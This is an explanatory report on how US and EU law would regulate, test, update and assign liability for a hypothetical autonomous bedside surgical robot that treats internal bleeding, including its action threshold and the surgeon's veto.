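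IEC 80601-2-77, the standard for robotic surgical equipment, adds requirements for basic safety and for functions whose failure would endanger the patient. It is more relevant to stop limits than to action thresholds, and its draft contained nothing specific to autonomy. According to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, most soft-tissue surgical robots are in practice medical electrical equipment rather than true robots, because they are not programmable and cannot act by themselves. The bedside robot can act by itself, so a developer who meets the standard would still have to justify the action threshold separately.

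Regulators can reject the developer's judgment. EU device law requires the benefits to outweigh the remaining risks, and a notified body checks the reasoning. When the FDA considers premarket approval, it weighs the benefits and risks itself and can attach conditions. For SEDASYS, it required an anaesthesia professional on site. From August 2028, Article 9 of the AI Act will also require risk management throughout the life of a high-risk system, including for reasonably foreseeable misuse. An example would be a tired night team relaxing the handover threshold.

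### Testing it

A developer who wants to test a device on patients in the United States before the FDA has authorised it needs an investigational device exemption. An ethics committee must approve the trial, and if the device could cause serious harm, the FDA must approve it too. The bedside robot clearly could cause serious harm, so its trial would need both approvals. Recruiting unconscious patients raises a separate question about consent.

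The exemption also restricts changes to the threshold during a trial. A developer generally needs the FDA's approval before making a change that could affect patients' safety or the validity of the results. Lowering the action threshold from 0.32 to 0.24 halfway through could affect both, since the robot would start treating patients it would previously have passed to a surgeon. A developer who is unsure which value to use should include both in the trial plan and compare them.

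The FDA has not finished its guidance on how to test AI in devices. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft marked "not for implementation". For the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if it has the resources. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that on 1 October 2026 the FDA moved it to its list of top priorities for the following 12 months. That list also includes final guidance on applications for surgical robots, which the FDA had published in draft a week earlier. Even final FDA guidance is not binding, but developers who depart from it have to persuade the FDA that their alternative complies with the law.

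A discussion paper the FDA (2026) released on 18 August is more relevant to autonomy, although it covers only devices that rely on generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper would grade risk on two scales. The first runs from software that only provides information to software that acts entirely by itself, and the second measures the harm a wrong output could cause. The bedside robot would be at the top of both scales.

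The paper also proposes assessing such devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. The developer would first test the device's knowledge and safety behaviour without patients, then confirm that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions. Possible methods range from recorded patient data to prospective studies and include shadow deployment, which resembles running a new threshold silently. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026. It is not obvious that a surgical robot would count as a generative AI device, though one like SRT-H, which puts its next step into words, might.

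In the draft white paper *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, surgeons Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues argue that software can score well on sensitivity and specificity without improving patients' outcomes. They want rigorous randomised trials for any technology that can start an irreversible action by itself. This is reasonable for the bedside robot, since its error rates alone cannot show whether treating early saves lives. But their top risk category also includes robots that a surgeon controls throughout, such as Versius, so it does not separate autonomy from other kinds of risk.

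In the EU, a class III device normally needs a clinical investigation. The AI Act will also require developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. These thresholds are pass marks for the test, such as a minimum sensitivity, and not the threshold at which the robot acts. Article 15 will require the developer to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A hospital could then compare the stated accuracy of two robots, but only if both developers measured it on similar patients.

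### Does Article 14 allow a robot that no one can stop in time?

Article 14 of the AI Act is the closest that EU or US law comes to requiring meaningful human control. A developer must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it during use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, guard against automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

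Suppose the bedside robot closes an artery within two seconds because the patient has only ten seconds left. The surgeon can press stop but will nearly always be too late to prevent the first movement. Article 14 does not set a minimum time for the overseer to react. It requires oversight measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and overseers must have the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The purpose of oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a developer could argue that a compulsory pause would defeat that purpose if the patient bled to death during it.

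On the other hand, the article calls for *effective* oversight during use. A button does not provide effective oversight if nobody can press it in time to prevent the movement, and a review the next day does not happen during use. If the human decision to switch the robot on were enough, the requirement to be able to interrupt the system would mean very little.

Whether Article 14 allows this probably depends on what the robot does in those two seconds. If it presses on the artery, the surgeon can still reverse the action, stop the robot before it goes further and take over, so a developer would have a fairly good case that the article allows it. If it cuts or permanently seals the vessel, the surgeon can neither prevent nor undo the action, and the developer's case is much weaker. Restricted unconditional autonomy, under which no surgeon can block the robot, seems incompatible with the article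 as written. No court can have settled these questions for medical devices, because the article's duty does not apply to them yet.

A stop button that simply cuts power to the motors might fail Article 14's safe-state requirement even if it works instantly, because a half-closed clamp can be more dangerous than a closed one. According to the FDA (2025), the brakes on the Maestro, a surgical robot with two arms that hold instruments, engage after a fault or a loss of power and prevent the arms from moving. Keeping still is sensible for a robot that holds a camera, but it would not always be safe for one that is halfway through closing a vessel.

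The United States has no general counterpart to Article 14. The FDA decides what supervision each device needs, so it could in principle approve a robot that nobody can stop in time if evidence showed that patients did better with it. It already approves implantable defibrillators, which deliver treatment before anyone could object.

### Would the robot be practising medicine?

Some writers doubt that the FDA could regulate such a robot, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017) reported that Yang said robots at levels 4 and 5 are outside the FDA's authority, a stronger claim about level 4 than Yang and colleagues made in their paper. The Register compares the robot to a scalpel, which the FDA can approve on the assumption that a qualified person will use it. If the robot makes the decisions, the article argues,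 nobody has checked whether it is qualified.

The FDA probably has legal authority over medical robots that make treatment decisions. US law defines a device by its purpose, and the definition covers any machine intended to diagnose or treat disease, including one that makes decisions. The law prevents the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's choice to use a legally marketed device on a particular patient, but this does not exempt the device itself from regulation. The FDA has also regulated machines that make decisions for decades. In 2004 it let a manufacturer sell a home defibrillator without a prescription, so the device could decide to shock someone with no clinician involved at any stage.

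The FDA has little experience in examining the skill needed to decide whether to open an injured abdomen, by which route and with what instrument. These decisions are much closer to what surgeons spend years learning than a defibrillator's decision to shock is. The proposal to assess generative AI devices for competence suggests that the FDA would try to learn how to examine this skill rather than leave the job to licensing boards.

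State law could also cause difficulties, because states generally allow only licensed people to practise medicine and a robot cannot hold a licence. A hospital would presumably want a named doctor to be responsible for the robot. That would satisfy the formalities, but it would not give the doctor any real control over a decision the robot makes in two seconds.

The medical profession can help however the legal question is resolved. Guzman and colleagues suggest that surgical societies help define clinical performance standards, because developers currently propose the metrics and the FDA judges whether they are adequate. For the bedside robot, the societies could help decide how many unnecessary interventions are acceptable for each bleed treated.

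### Changing it after approval

US law normally requires a new 510(k) before a developer changes an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The test is stricter for a device with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the approval. Changing an action threshold that decides who undergoes an intervention would meet either test. Since December 2022, however, the law has allowed developers to describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, included in the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

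The 2024 version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan include a short list of specific changes, a protocol for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of benefits and risks. The developer must set the criteria for passing those tests before making the change. The plan cannot alter the device's intended use, and it generally should not alter the patients or conditions for which the FDA authorised the device.

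#### What Maestro's plan covers

Such plans can be narrow in surgery. On 27 June 2025, the FDA cleared a version of the Maestro with a change control plan for ScoPilot, a function that recognises an instrument in the video on request and moves the camera to follow it. The surgeon moves the instruments by hand, and the Maestro's arms hold them in place.

The plan allows the developer, Moon Surgical, to retrain the recognition software in two ways. It can use new data to make the software recognise known types of instrument more accurately, including those of other brands, and it can add cautery hooks as a new type. Each update must pass the same kind of tests as the original software. Users receive a release note and a new manual, and a company employee installs the update.

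The plan does not let the robot decide whether to treat a patient. If ScoPilot fails to recognise a hook, the camera does not follow it, and the surgeon can move the camera by hand. The plan is therefore a precedent for updating what a robot recognises, but hardly one for changing an action threshold. Other robots have no such plan. The FDA cleared a version of the da Vinci SP in December 2025 without one, so significant changes to that version need a new application.

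#### Which changes a plan could cover for an emergency robot

None of the FDA's published examples involves a threshold for starting surgery. The nearest is a hypothetical patient monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its developer may retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity does not fall by more than a margin set in advance. If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the developer must submit a new application before advertising that ability.

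The following answers for the bedside robot are inferences from the guidance, and the FDA could take a stricter view of a class III device.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the bleeding detector on more scans of the same kind | Probably | The aim is better performance for the same use |
| Accept images from a new ultrasound probe | Probably | The plan can list minimum specifications for the probe |
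| Move the action threshold within a stated range | Possibly | The developer can test it, but one error becomes more common |
| Calculate the threshold from each hospital's response time | Possibly | Plans may include local changes if they state what justifies them |
| Treat pregnant patients, whom the original authorisation excluded | Almost certainly not | The patients are outside the authorised group |
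| Treat without a surgeon available, when the authorisation required one | Almost certainly not | The change removes a safeguard on which the FDA relied |

The third row is the hardest. The FDA expects changes under a plan to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. Unlike retraining, moving the threshold of an unchanged detector cannot improve it in every respect. Whether a move from 0.32 to 0.24 is an improvement depends on the ratio of benefit to harm, so the plan would have to state that ratio and the FDA would have to accept it.

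A clear pass mark would make such a plan more credible. In the earlier example, 120 recorded patients had estimates between 0.24 and 0.32, and about 34 of them (28%) should have been bleeding. More than 24% of this group must be bleeding for immediate treatment to do more good than waiting. With only 120 patients, a result of 28% could easily occur by chance even if the true share were 24%. To be 95% confident that the true share exceeds 24%, the developer would need the same result in about 300 patients in that range. If 4% of all patients fall in the range, the developer would need about 7,500 recorded patients in total.

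A developer could avoid much of this by asking the FDA in the original application to authorise an adjustable range, as with implantable defibrillators. A physician who then chose 0.24 instead of 0.32 would be using the device as authorised and not modifying it. The developer would still have to show that the robot is acceptably safe throughout the range.

The guidance also covers changes that software makes without a person approving each one. The FDA is willing to consider such changes and suggests that developers set boundaries for them. It strongly encourages early discussion of plans for high-risk and life-sustaining devices, and notes that some changes may not be suitable for a plan on any device. The FDA might well refuse a plan that lets an emergency robot adjust its own action threshold after every patient.

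Developers have to follow an authorised plan exactly. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan allows the retraining, but the company has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it needs a new application. Selling a device after a significant departure from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek to seize the device or ask a court to stop the sales. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too.

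In the EU, the notified body must approve any change to a class III device that could affect its safety or performance. The AI Act has a narrower counterpart to the US plan. If a system continues to learn after its release, the Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the developer specified in advance and the original assessment covered. The Act will also apply to robots on the market before August 2028 if the developer significantly changes their design after that date. Lowering an old robot's action threshold might count as such a change, so a developer planning to do this should ask its notified body early.

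### Reporting failures

US manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, but only five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they recurred. In the EU, manufacturers have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if it involves a death, and 2 days if it poses a serious threat to public health. The EU's AI Act also requires incident reports, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so that companies do not have to report the same injury twice.

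A badly chosen threshold is hard to catch this way. Suppose the robot estimates a 0.20 probability of bleeding, does not intervene because its threshold is 0.24, and the patient dies of a bleed. The robot has not malfunctioned, but US rules count inadequate design as a possible cause of death, so the manufacturer may still have to report the case. However, someone first has to suspect that the threshold was to blame and not the injury. Even a perfectly calibrated robot will miss a bleed in one of every five patients given that estimate.

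EU law is better suited to this problem because it requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents or expected side effects if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. Tracking these trends might reveal a slow rise in needless interventions even if no single case looked unusual. This works only if the manufacturer has stated in advance how many to expect.

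*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* reports criticism that the US and UK incident databases do not adequately capture failures specific to AI, and recommends adding categories such as model drift. For an emergency robot, each incident report should also include the event log, so that an investigator can tell whether the detector misread the scan or the threshold was too high.

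### Autonomy at levels 4 and 5

No regulator seems to have written a route to market specifically for surgical robots at level 4 or 5. Developers can seek premarket approval in the United States and class III assessment in the EU, but neither process specifies what evidence would justify removing the surgeon. The FDA's draft guidance on "robotically assisted" devices is not an obvious source for this either. Lee and colleagues explain that the FDA has preferred this term since 2015 because it regards the robots it has cleared as having no autonomy.

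Lee and colleagues also worry that premarket approval would be too slow and expensive for small companies and for specialties with few patients. Emergency robots would be especially affected, because their trials are difficult and the remote clinics that need them most are not rich. Rather than lower its standards of evidence, the FDA could help by stating early which results would let a developer move from a surgeon approving each treatment to a surgeon holding a veto, and then to no surgeon at all. It did something similar for SEDASYS when it specified how many failures would keep the anaesthesia professional on site.

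### Military use

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so an army in the EU could use a robot that Article 14 would bar from civilian hospitals. If the developer also sold the robot to those hospitals, the civilian version would have to comply with Article 14.

In the United States, the manager of MASH expects companies to seek ordinary FDA authorization eventually. In a declared military emergency, however, the FDA can authorize an unapproved device faster if it may be effective and its likely benefits outweigh its risks, which is a lower standard than for premarket approval. This could be reasonable for a soldier who would otherwise die, but the first people a robot treats without a surgeon's approval might then be those for whom the law requires the least evidence.

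The Pentagon's directive on autonomy, 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it covers weapons, not robots that treat the wounded. The FDA could attach conditions to an emergency authorization, such as a minimum action threshold or a requirement that a medic be able to stop the robot, but no rule requires it to impose either one.

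## May a robot act without a person's approval, and who answers for the result?

Implanted defibrillators already treat people without anyone's approval, and few people object. An emergency surgical robot is harder to justify because it can do more damage and its developer will have less evidence that it works. There is still a reasonable case for letting it start a reversible treatment without approval when the patient cannot wait. The case for making the robot impossible to block is much weaker. If the treatment goes wrong, a patient in the EU can usually bring a claim against the developer, whereas US law may bar the same claim because the FDA approved the device.

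### Two conditions for human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 argued that someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is not really in control. Writers on surgery usually apply the phrase to the surgeon at the bedside. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it more broadly, so that nobody has to be present when the machine acts, but two conditions must hold.

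The first, which they call tracking, is that the system responds both to the relevant facts and to people's reasons for acting or holding back. They give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs showed snow. The imaginary bedside robot could fail in the same way. If most of the bleeding patients in its training data had been scanned with a portable probe, it might treat the probe's grainy images as a sign of bleeding. The developer can test for this by scanning healthy people with the same probe.

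Responding to reasons is harder. When a surgeon walks into the room, there is a good reason to wait, so the action threshold in the earlier example should rise from 0.09 to 0.50. A robot that doesn't detect the surgeon's arrival will keep treating at 0.09, which the people who chose that value would no longer want. It will also miss a card in the patient's wallet refusing surgery, unless someone can enter the refusal.

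The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineers know that the robot sometimes mistakes old injuries for fresh bleeds but assume the hospital's surgeons will catch these mistakes. The surgeon on duty accepts responsibility for the robot but has never heard of the problem. Nobody then meets the condition, which creates what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call a responsibility gap. Naming a responsible surgeon for each shift closes the gap only if that surgeon has learned the robot's limits.

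A robot can meet both conditions and still act wrongly. For example, a hospital could set a low threshold to bill for more procedures, and its robot would be fully under control.

### What the surgeon needs at each level

Ficuciello and colleagues apply the narrower, bedside meaning to surgical robots, one autonomy level at a time:

| Level | What the surgeon must be able to do | What makes this difficult |
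|---|---|---|
| 0 | Check that the robot carries out the intended movement | Very little, because the surgeon controls every movement |
| 1 | Override the robot's corrections | The robot may resist a movement that the surgeon made on purpose |
| 2 | Watch the task and step in promptly | Soft tissue shifts unpredictably, and the robot adapts to it in ways the surgeon must also judge |
| 3 | Understand the proposed strategy, compare it with others and choose in time | The surgeon may not be able to tell why the software proposed it |

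They point out a conflict at level 2. A robot that joins tiny blood vessels by itself could let less experienced surgeons offer operations that only a few experts can perform today, but perhaps only those experts can tell when the robot is doing it badly. The problem is worse for emergency robots, since they would be most useful in places with no surgeon at all. At level 3, it may grow if developers train software on strategies that other robots devised, because surgeons will find those harder to interpret than strategies that came from people.

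The surgeon's duties also affect who is to blame. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that a surgeon may be responsible for harm that more careful supervision could have prevented. A surgeon who supervised properly can reject the blame, which may then pass to someone else. If the robot completes its action in two seconds, no supervision could have prevented the harm, so the surgeon will rarely be to blame.

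### The argument for a robot that nobody can block

Ficuciello and colleagues considered levels 4 and 5 too remote to analyse in detail. They made an exception for restricted unconditional autonomy, the level at which nobody can block the robot's one emergency task. In their view, if a bleeding patient could die while the robot waits for approval, a doctor's duty to benefit the patient may outweigh the rule that a surgeon stays in control.

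They first suggest that the robot could start by default, leaving the surgeon a brief chance to veto. They then ask whether the surgeon should be able to block it at all.

The need for speed supports the first stage much better than the second, which removes the surgeon's veto. If the surgeon is too slow to use the veto, keeping it does the patient no harm. Removing it helps only if surgeons would block too many correct treatments.

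They might. Let *p* be the probability that a patient the robot is about to treat is really bleeding, *x* the share of needless treatments that the surgeon blocks, and *y* the share of correct treatments that the surgeon blocks. With *B* and *H* as the benefit and harm of treatment, and assuming that a blocked patient loses the whole benefit, the veto helps patients on average if

(1 − *p*)*xH* > *pyB*

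If *p* is 0.95 and *B* is ten times *H*, the surgeon has to be more than 190 times as likely to block a needless treatment as a correct one. A surgeon who catches half the needless treatments could wrongly block at most about one correct treatment in 380, and nobody could be that accurate after looking at a scan for a few seconds.

However, this assumes that the robot is working normally. If a faulty probe means that only 30% of the patients the robot is about to treat are bleeding, the surgeon needs to be only a little over four times as likely to block a needless treatment as a needed one, which is much more realistic. The veto also looks better if the surgeon can treat a wrongly blocked patient soon afterwards. Hospitals should probably keep the veto, mainly as insurance against unexpected faults. To prevent surgeons from blocking the robot in a panic, the developer could put the control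 under a cover and train staff to use it only for listed reasons, such as a known fault or a patient's refusal.

### Is there enough evidence that the robot is better?

The argument also depends on the robot being better than the surgeon at this task. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest granting restricted unconditional autonomy based on comparisons between robots and people. They add that some future robots may do things no surgeon can, which would leave no human performance to compare them with.

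Good comparisons are hardest to make in emergencies. Suppose a robot reduces the death rate from 30% to 20%, a very large improvement. A trial would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Ten hospitals with 20 suitable patients each per year would need almost three years to enroll them.

Supporters can reply that evidence for the alternative is also scarce, since nobody has shown that surgeons make good decisions in ten seconds. They can add that even a mediocre robot is an improvement if a patient will otherwise die before help arrives. This is a good argument for using the robot where no surgeon can come, but hardly anyone there could block it, so preventing people from blocking it would add little. In a hospital with a surgeon in the room, the robot has to do better than the surgeon.

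Developers can collect much of the evidence on whether to remove the surgeon's veto while surgeons still have it. Each time a surgeon blocks a treatment, a later scan or operation may show whether the patient was bleeding. If most of the blocked treatments would have been correct, the case for removing the veto is stronger. Until someone has collected these figures, there is no good reason to remove it.

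### Does a threshold set in advance count as human control?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would allow a robot to act without a person's approval, because they think human control doesn't have to be close in time or place to the action. The system can follow the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of the operator's. They describe collision avoidance systems in aircraft, which pilots follow by default in split-second emergencies. The pilot exercises part of the control earlier, by checking that the cockpit will allow the right action. Similarly, the people who choose a robot's action threshold can study thousands of cases and consult patients beforehand.

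The best objection is that the people who set the threshold decided about a group and never saw the patient. In the debate over weapons, Peter Asaro and others insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. A surgeon at the bedside may notice something that no one considered when setting the threshold, such as a second torn artery. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also reject the idea that following existing procedures is enough, since the people in charge may not understand what the machine can do. In their aviation example, the pilot can still override the system, so the example supports letting a robot act without approval, but not making it impossible to block.

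Setting a threshold in advance gives people control over how the robot treats patients like those they considered, but not over how it treats patients they failed to foresee. It never gives the surgeon in the room meaningful human control in the narrower sense. A robot could still reasonably press on a vessel or inflate a balloon inside a leaking artery without approval, because a surgeon can undo either action.

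Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that a machine should never control whether a person lives or dies, however well it performs. In medicine, this principle would also rule out implanted defibrillators. Unlike a weapon, which acts against its target, a medical robot is supposed to act for the patient, who can sometimes agree to it beforehand.

### What patients can agree to beforehand

Before planned robotic surgery, a patient can agree to let the robot treat sudden bleeding by itself. Someone whose doctors are monitoring a known aneurysm can do the same. A soldier can also agree before deployment, but may find it hard to refuse.

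Ficuciello and colleagues expect the surgeon's override powers to matter to patients especially in the early years, when there are no reliable statistics on how the robot behaves. They also discuss telling patients how the robot compares with conventional surgery and suggest that an engineer could answer questions the surgeon can't.

Doctors can explain a threshold of 0.24 by its consequences. If the robot's estimates are accurate, about three in four patients with an estimated bleeding probability of exactly 0.24 are not bleeding, and the robot will treat them anyway. If a patient with an aneurysm consented when the threshold was 0.32 and the developer has since lowered it to 0.24, the hospital should ask for consent again.

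Many people would probably oppose letting a robot act without a person's approval. When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 US adults in December 2022, 59% said they would not want AI-based robots used in their own surgery, and 40% said they would. But the question was about surgery in general, and someone who would refuse a robot for a planned operation might accept one if the alternative were bleeding to death. The survey also did not distinguish robots that a surgeon can stop from robots that nobody can.

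### Patients who cannot be asked

Doctors may generally give urgent treatment to an unconscious patient without consent, on the assumption that the patient would want it, unless they know of a refusal. That assumption is easy to make about treatment by a robot when no surgeon is coming, but it is much less safe when a surgeon is in the next room, because many people say they would not want a robot.

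That principle covers ordinary treatment and not experiments, and the first emergency robots will be experimental. US rules normally require researchers to get consent from every participant or the participant's legal representative. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) introduced what it calls a "narrow exception" for emergency research, section 50.24 of the agency's regulations. According to eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, an ethics committee can approve a trial without consent if a doctor who is not involved in the trial agrees and all of these conditions hold:

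- The patients' lives are in danger, and the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
- The patients cannot consent, treatment must start before a representative could consent, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely participants in advance.
- Animal and other studies suggest that the patients themselves could benefit, and the risks are reasonable.
- Researchers could not practicably carry out the trial in any other way.

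The researchers must also consult the communities where the trial will take place, publish their plans and results, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. They must work out how long treatment can wait and use that time to try to reach the patient's representative. If they can't, they must try to reach a relative, who may object to the patient taking part. Afterwards, they must tell patients or their families about the trial and let them end the patient's participation.

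The bedside robot would meet some of these conditions only in certain places. At a remote clinic without a surgeon, the available treatment for internal bleeding is clearly unsatisfactory. In a trauma centre, surgery often works, so researchers would have to limit the trial to bleeds that kill before a surgeon can operate. The rule therefore makes a trial easiest to justify where nobody could save the patient if the robot made a mistake.

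Aneurysms, Ficuciello and colleagues' example, are also a difficult case. Many people don't know they have one until it bursts, but others are already under a doctor's care, and researchers could ask for their consent in advance. With slower bleeds, such as many of those in MASH, there may be time to phone the family.

Researchers could also use the community consultation to ask people how many needless interventions they would find acceptable, since the robot may treat them without asking for their consent.

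### One wrong decision, three possible defendants

Suppose the bedside robot scans a crash victim who has an old, healed injury. It estimates a 0.30 probability of bleeding, above its threshold of 0.24, and closes an artery that was not bleeding. The patient loses a kidney. An investigation finds that the developer's software overestimates the risk in people with old injuries, that the hospital had put off replacing a worn probe, and that the surgeon on duty had two seconds' warning and was looking at another scan.

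A needless intervention alone doesn't prove that the robot was defective. Even if its estimates were perfectly accurate, 70% of patients given a 0.30 probability of bleeding would not be bleeding. The patient has to show a fault in the software or in the choice of threshold.

#### In the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes developers liable for defective products, including software, whether or not they were careless. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while robots on the market before then stay under the 1985 directive. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that start date, which is one day earlier than in the original wording.

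Each country must first put the new rules into national law. Hungary had done so by June 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). By August, eight other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, had published bills, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, since updated).

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. According to the introductory notes in the Council of the European Union's text (2024), expectations are particularly high for life-sustaining medical devices. The notes also state that a warning cannot make a defective product safe, and that foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. A developer therefore could not escape liability just by telling surgeons to watch the robot closely.

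The directive might also help a patient whom the robot wrongly left untreated. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. The directive's notes give a smoke alarm as an example, but nobody has tested whether the same reasoning applies to a robot that misses a bleed.

The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. This would be almost impossible without the developer's data, so a patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure, which could include the robot's event log. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If the case is still too complex to prove, the court may presume a defect once the patient shows that one was likely. The developer can rebut either presumption. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge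 of the time, though countries may restrict that defence.

The worn probe and the surgeon's inattention do not reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. The patient can also sue the hospital and the surgeon separately for negligence. The surgeon has a good defence, because two seconds was too short to do anything. The hospital's defence is much weaker, because it had plenty of time to replace the probe.

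#### In the United States

An injured patient can normally sue a manufacturer under state law, for example over a dangerous design or an inadequate warning. For devices with premarket approval, *Riegel v. Medtronic* removed most of that right. In that case, a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery after his doctor inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above the label's limit of 8. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) ruled 8 to 1 that the FDA's approval barred the claims against the manufacturer.

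The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that the ruling covers claims of strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing or labelling. The ruling bars these claims to the extent that they would impose requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. If the FDA had approved the bedside robot with a threshold of 0.24, a patient almost certainly could not argue in court that the threshold should have been 0.50. The patient could still sue if the developer had broken the FDA's requirements, for example by shipping the robot with a threshold of 0.14.

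The Court's reasoning applies rather well to decision thresholds. A jury sees the person a design injured but not the people it saved. If juries punished every needless intervention, developers would raise their thresholds and more patients would bleed to death. On the other hand, the FDA does not compensate anyone, so if it approves a robot on weak evidence, the injured patient bears the loss.

Patients can still bring most claims over devices that went through 510(k), because that process mainly checks that a device is equivalent to an older one. A robot that acts alone will probably need premarket approval, so its developer would, perversely, have more protection from lawsuits than the developer of a surgeon-controlled robot. Patients would then have more reason to sue the hospital and the surgeon, even though the surgeon had only two seconds to prevent the harm.

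A compensation fund that developers pay into would be fairer. The United States has a similar system for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on vaccines. Soldiers would need such a fund even more, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that they generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. A 2019 law lets them claim for malpractice in military hospitals, but it would not help a soldier injured by a robot on the battlefield.

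### If a clinician changed the threshold

Whoever changed the threshold bears more of the responsibility, but how much more depends on whether the developer allowed the change. No court has decided such a case, so the entries below are inferences from the directive and *Riegel*.

| Change | European Union | United States, with premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon lowers the threshold from 0.24 to 0.15, within the developer's range | The surgeon is liable if the choice was careless, and the developer if the range included unsafe values | The patient can sue the surgeon, but probably cannot argue that the approved range was too wide |
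| A hospital bypasses a lock and sets the threshold to 0.05 | The hospital may be liable as if it were the manufacturer | The patient can sue the hospital, and the developer only if it broke an FDA requirement |
| The developer lowers the threshold in an update | The developer stays liable | *Riegel* probably protects the developer if the FDA authorised the change |
| A hospital fails to install a safety update | The developer may have a defence, and the patient can sue the hospital for negligence | The patient can sue the hospital for negligence |

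The second row depends on whether the change is a "substantial modification" under EU law. Unless product safety rules define the term differently, it means a change that the developer's original risk assessment did not foresee, that alters the product's performance, purpose or type, and that increases the risk or changes the hazard. A surgeon's choice within the permitted range would not normally qualify, because the developer foresaw it, but changing a locked threshold to 0.05 probably would.

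Even then, the directive treats the hospital as a manufacturer only if it then puts the altered robot on the market or into service. A hospital that uses the robot only on its own patients is not obviously doing either. The Council's notes suggest that a substantial software change counts as putting a new product into service, but a court would have to decide. If the lock was easy to bypass, the developer could also be liable.

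According to the notes, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Under that principle, a developer whose robot adjusts its own threshold could not avoid liability by blaming the learning process.

A change to the threshold matters only if it affected what the robot did. Suppose the surgeon had lowered the threshold from 0.24 to 0.15 before the crash victim arrived. The robot's estimate was 0.30, so it would have closed the artery at either setting, and the change did not cause the injury. With an estimate of 0.20, it would have closed the artery only because of the surgeon's change. The patient can find out which happened only if the robot recorded the estimate, the threshold and the person who set it.
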